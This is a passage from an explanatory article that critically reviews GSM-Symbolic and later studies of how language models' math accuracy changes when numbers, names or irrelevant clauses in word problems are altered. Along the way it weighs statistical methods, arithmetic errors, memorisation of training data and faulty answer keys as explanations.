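ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 article by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, criticised the statistics. GSM-Symbolic had presented the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning, since the sets differ only in names and numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. But if a model solves each of N problems with probability p, independently, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of

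√(N p (1 − p))

If Phi-3.5-mini solves each problem with probability 0.821, chance alone would give its scores on sets of 100 problems a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.4. At 3.8, we would expect the best and worst of 50 sets to differ by about 17 points, so the variation needs no special explanation.

Chance also affects the score on the original problems, because there are only 100 of them. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. That range includes the model's 82.1% score on the new versions. The significance test in GSM-Symbolic treated the 88% as exact.

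In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that each answer is like the toss of a weighted coin. They argue that a model that truly understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in names, because the calculation is identical. Gemma 2 9B does not solve every version. A perfectly reliable solver would meet this standard, but a model can fall short of it by making occasional slips, as people do. The argument is also about names, so it doesn't show that new numbers lower accuracy.

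### Fifty versions of one problem

Both calculations treat the 50 versions of a template as separate problems, when they are one problem with different details. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the 100 templates and never solves the other 40. Its score of 3,000 out of 5,000 looks like a precise estimate of 60%, but the 49 extra versions of each template add no information, so the estimate is only as precise as one from 100 problems.

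Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dealt with this by using a mixed model, a standard method in psychology and linguistics for test items that come in groups. It estimates how hard each template is for a given language model and asks whether the new versions are harder than the original of the same template. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a version of template t, then

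log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × new + uₜ

Here "new" is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original problem. The term uₜ is positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones, and the method assumes these values follow a bell curve centered on zero. If β₁ is negative, the new versions are harder.

The exponential of β₁ is an odds ratio. For Phi-2 it was 0.23, so new numbers and names cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter. If Phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving a template's original problem (odds of 4 to 1), its chance of solving a new version would be about 48%.

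The templates differed a lot in difficulty. For Phi-2, the standard deviation of uₜ was about 2.5, so a template one standard deviation easier than average had about 12 times the odds of a correct answer. This variation makes it important to treat versions of the same problem as a group. To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the formula, and repeated this 2,000 times. They drew whole templates instead of single answers to keep versions of the same problem together.

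They ran 20 of the open models from the original study again. The change was statistically significant for eight of them, and in all eight it was a drop:

| Model | Original problems | New versions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 |
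| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 |

With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we should expect about one false positive even if nothing has changed. Only Phi-2's drop remains significant after correction for this.

The other models may also have been affected. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a drop of this size is hard to detect in a single model. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.14 to 1.81, which is consistent with either a large drop or a rise.

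The 19 drops also aren't independent evidence, because every model was tested on the same 100 original problems. If those were a little easier than the new versions, nearly every score would fall. Training on the published problems would have a similar effect on many models at once. The results are good evidence that these models generally do worse on the new versions, but only weak evidence of why.

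Results for individual models also differed between the replication and the original study. Llama 3 8B's score rose by 13.6 points in GSM-Symbolic but fell by 7.6 points in the replication. Długosz and colleagues suggest that different model versions or small differences in the prompt may be responsible. The repeated scores in GSM-Symbolic, including those for Llama 3 8B, are another likely cause.

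### The new numbers were larger

*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes three levels of testing. The first uses existing problems, the second changes their values or names or adds irrelevant information, and the third makes more sophisticated changes. The paper argues that a true reasoner should do equally well at the first two levels. This is fair only if the changed problems are no harder than the originals, and GSM-Symbolic's changed problems were harder.

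In the toy problem, GSM-Symbolic draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. These ranges can't produce the published problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. The ICLR Blogposts article estimates the effect on accuracy, using a separate test of how well two models add numbers of different lengths. With GSM-Symbolic's ranges, Phi-3.5-mini should get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for ranges around the published values. That 4.5-point difference equals most of the 5.9-point drop in the model's overall score. But for the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the difference is only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

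Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers across the whole set of original and new problems using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, so the share of numbers at or below some value is 12 percentage points lower in the new problems. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). GSM-Symbolic had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

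To test whether this matters, they gave each problem a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum covers every whole number that the problem states in digits. For the toy problem, γ is 5.1 with the published values and 6.8 with the invented ones. Adding γ to the mixed model, as a difference from its average, gives

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × γ + uₜ

With this term included, β₁ measures the effect of a new version whose numbers are no larger than the original's. That effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For three of those four, larger numbers clearly went with lower accuracy. This supports larger numbers as the explanation, but an effect can also lose significance because its estimate becomes less certain, which tends to happen when two explanations overlap as much as "new" and "larger numbers" do here.

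Mirzadeh and colleagues had also looked at arithmetic, and concluded that it was too reliable to matter much. Of the equations that the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct for the original problems and 98.3% for the new versions. Even this small difference adds up over several calculations. If a solution has four calculations and errors are independent, all four are right 95.7% of the time for the original problems and 93.4% for the new versions. That gap is 2.3 points, compared with the 3.4-point fall in the model's accuracy in the replication.

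Both critical studies argue that arithmetic errors shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. I think most readers would agree when a model writes the right formula and then adds wrongly. But arithmetic errors and reasoning errors aren't always easy to separate. Długosz and colleagues cite a test with much larger numbers, in which models often chose worse solution steps even when an external program did the calculations.

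### Different models failed for different reasons

For the eight models with a significant drop, Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt. One version reworded the solution steps. Another first listed the known quantities and the quantity to find. In two more versions, the model wrote a short Python function and a computer ran it, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original and new problems for four of the models, with the simpler of the two code prompts:

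| Model | Original prompt | Reworded steps | Listed quantities | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 |

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Its accuracy fell significantly with every prompt that required arithmetic but with neither of the code prompts. It seems to have set up most of the new problems just as well as the old ones and then miscalculated.

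Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2B has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its accuracy no longer fell between the original and new problems when the solution listed the quantities first. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because listing the quantities raised accuracy on the new problems by only 3.6 points. The gap closed mainly because the model solved fewer of the original problems, 12 instead of 21.

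For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training, since the drop was significant only with the original prompt. But rewording the steps reduced Gemma 2 9B's drop only from 7.9 to 5.5 points, and these drops are hardly different even though only the first is statistically significant. Llama 3 8B mostly struggled with the unfamiliar formats and often gave no answer.

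These explanations are tentative, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge, because they observed only the models' answers. The study undermines the broad conclusion of GSM-Symbolic, but it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do, because the models tested had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and none was recent.

### Changing one number

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to measuring recall directly, because it counts old answers. The researchers used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages to test three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason using output from its R1 model. These models sometimes gave the right answer without writing any reasoning trace, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models had calculated it internally or remembered it.

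For each model, they selected the problems that it solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They then made two versions of each. In one, a program added a small amount, usually 1 or 2, to a single number. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problem and kept all the numbers. These are the results in English:

| Model | Old answer after edit, no trace | Old answer after edit, with trace | Paraphrase correct, no trace | Paraphrase correct, with trace |
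|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The largest model probably recalled the old answers much less often than it first appears to have. The apparent rates are about a third of the problems, or a fifth when the model could reason first.

The study counts an old answer if it appears in any of ten attempts. A rate of 32% could mean that the model gave the old answer in all ten attempts at 32% of the problems, or in only one of the ten attempts at each of those problems. The share of single attempts with the old answer, which is the rate a user who asks once would see, is therefore between 3.2% and 32% with no trace and between 2% and 20% with one.

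Some of the edits also left the answer unchanged. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini solve both versions of the problems selected for R1-Qwen-32B in English, it gave the same answer to both in 10% of cases. If the answer really was the same in those cases and R1-Qwen-32B found it each time, the old-answer share among the remaining problems is

(32 − 10) / 90 ≈ 24% without a trace

(20 − 10) / 90 ≈ 11% with a trace

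These are still rates for ten attempts.

The edits were also small, so the old and new answers are often close together. If the toy problem had 9 stuffed animals instead of 8, the answer would change from 14 to 13. A model that solves it without writing out the steps could easily be off by one and answer 14 by accident, especially with ten attempts. A good control would count how often the model answers 12, which is equally far from the right answer but was never the published answer. If 12 were as common as 14, the 14s would not be evidence of recall.

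Adding 1 to a number can leave a word problem without a whole-number answer. If 12 sweets shared equally among 4 children become 13, a model might reasonably treat the 13 as a typing error and answer 3. GSM-Symbolic avoided this by setting conditions on the values.

Part of the fall to 81% on the paraphrased problems is probably also due to chance, not the new wording. The test used only problems that every model had solved at least once in ten attempts. But across all 250 English problems, R1-Qwen-32B was right on only about 20% of single attempts without a trace. It probably solved many of the selected problems by luck in one or two attempts out of ten, and would fail some of these in a second round even with the wording unchanged. Running the original problems again would have shown how many.

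Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recalculate, which seems right for English. A reasoning trace made old answers less common for every model and language in the study, as we would expect if writing out the steps makes a model use the numbers it is given. Without a trace, old answers were generally more common in languages with less training text. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Swahili, the rate of old answers was 52% without a trace and 19% with one.

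### Clauses that shouldn't matter

GSM-Symbolic is best known for a different edit, which adds a clause that does not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

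Adding a clause to a problem leaves the correct answer unchanged only if the clause is irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its version of these problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and accepted only 117 of 945 as irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the score. On the accepted problems, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

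With only 117 problems, the test could miss a small effect. The choice of judge also mattered, since the first accepted 12% of the clauses and the second accepted 36%. But the drop was within chance whichever judge selected the clauses. A schoolchild might also wonder why a problem mentions that some kiwis are small if their size doesn't affect the answer. Much of the famous drop therefore probably came from faults in the answer key.

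### Newer models

The score drops in small models from 2023 and 2024 don't show that language models in general can't reason. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder than GSM8K's. Recalled solutions to school problems can't explain that score. It is still unclear how much of a strong model's score on a particular published test comes from having seen that test.

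There is surprisingly little good evidence on this for word problems. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, gives these scores on GSM-Symbolic:

| Model | New versions | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 26.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 78.2% | 56.3% |

The table has no scores for the original problems, so it can't show whether accuracy dropped when the numbers changed. Ni still interprets the results as showing that GPT-5.4 copes well with changed numbers and that Gemini 3 collapses without extended reasoning. The lower scores are also hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about ten points higher on the harder problems, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored lower than Phi-2 did in 2024, even though it got 92.5% of Ni's basic number tasks right at ordinary lengths.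 An error in extracting the models' answers seems a more likely cause than an inability to do school maths. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which also tested Opus 4.6, treats the benchmark as saturated by current models.

The clearest result from changing values for a recent model comes from a test on programs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) changed the inputs to short programs in CruxEval, a test in which a model predicts a program's output. As with a word problem whose numbers change, the method stays the same but the right answer can change. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on the published inputs and 19.52 points lower on the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs.

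Gemini's result makes it unlikely that the new inputs were faulty or much too hard, though they could still have been harder for GPT-5.2. The drop is consistent with GPT-5.2 having seen the published inputs and outputs in training, but accuracy alone can't confirm this. The researchers would have to count how many of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions matched the published outputs.
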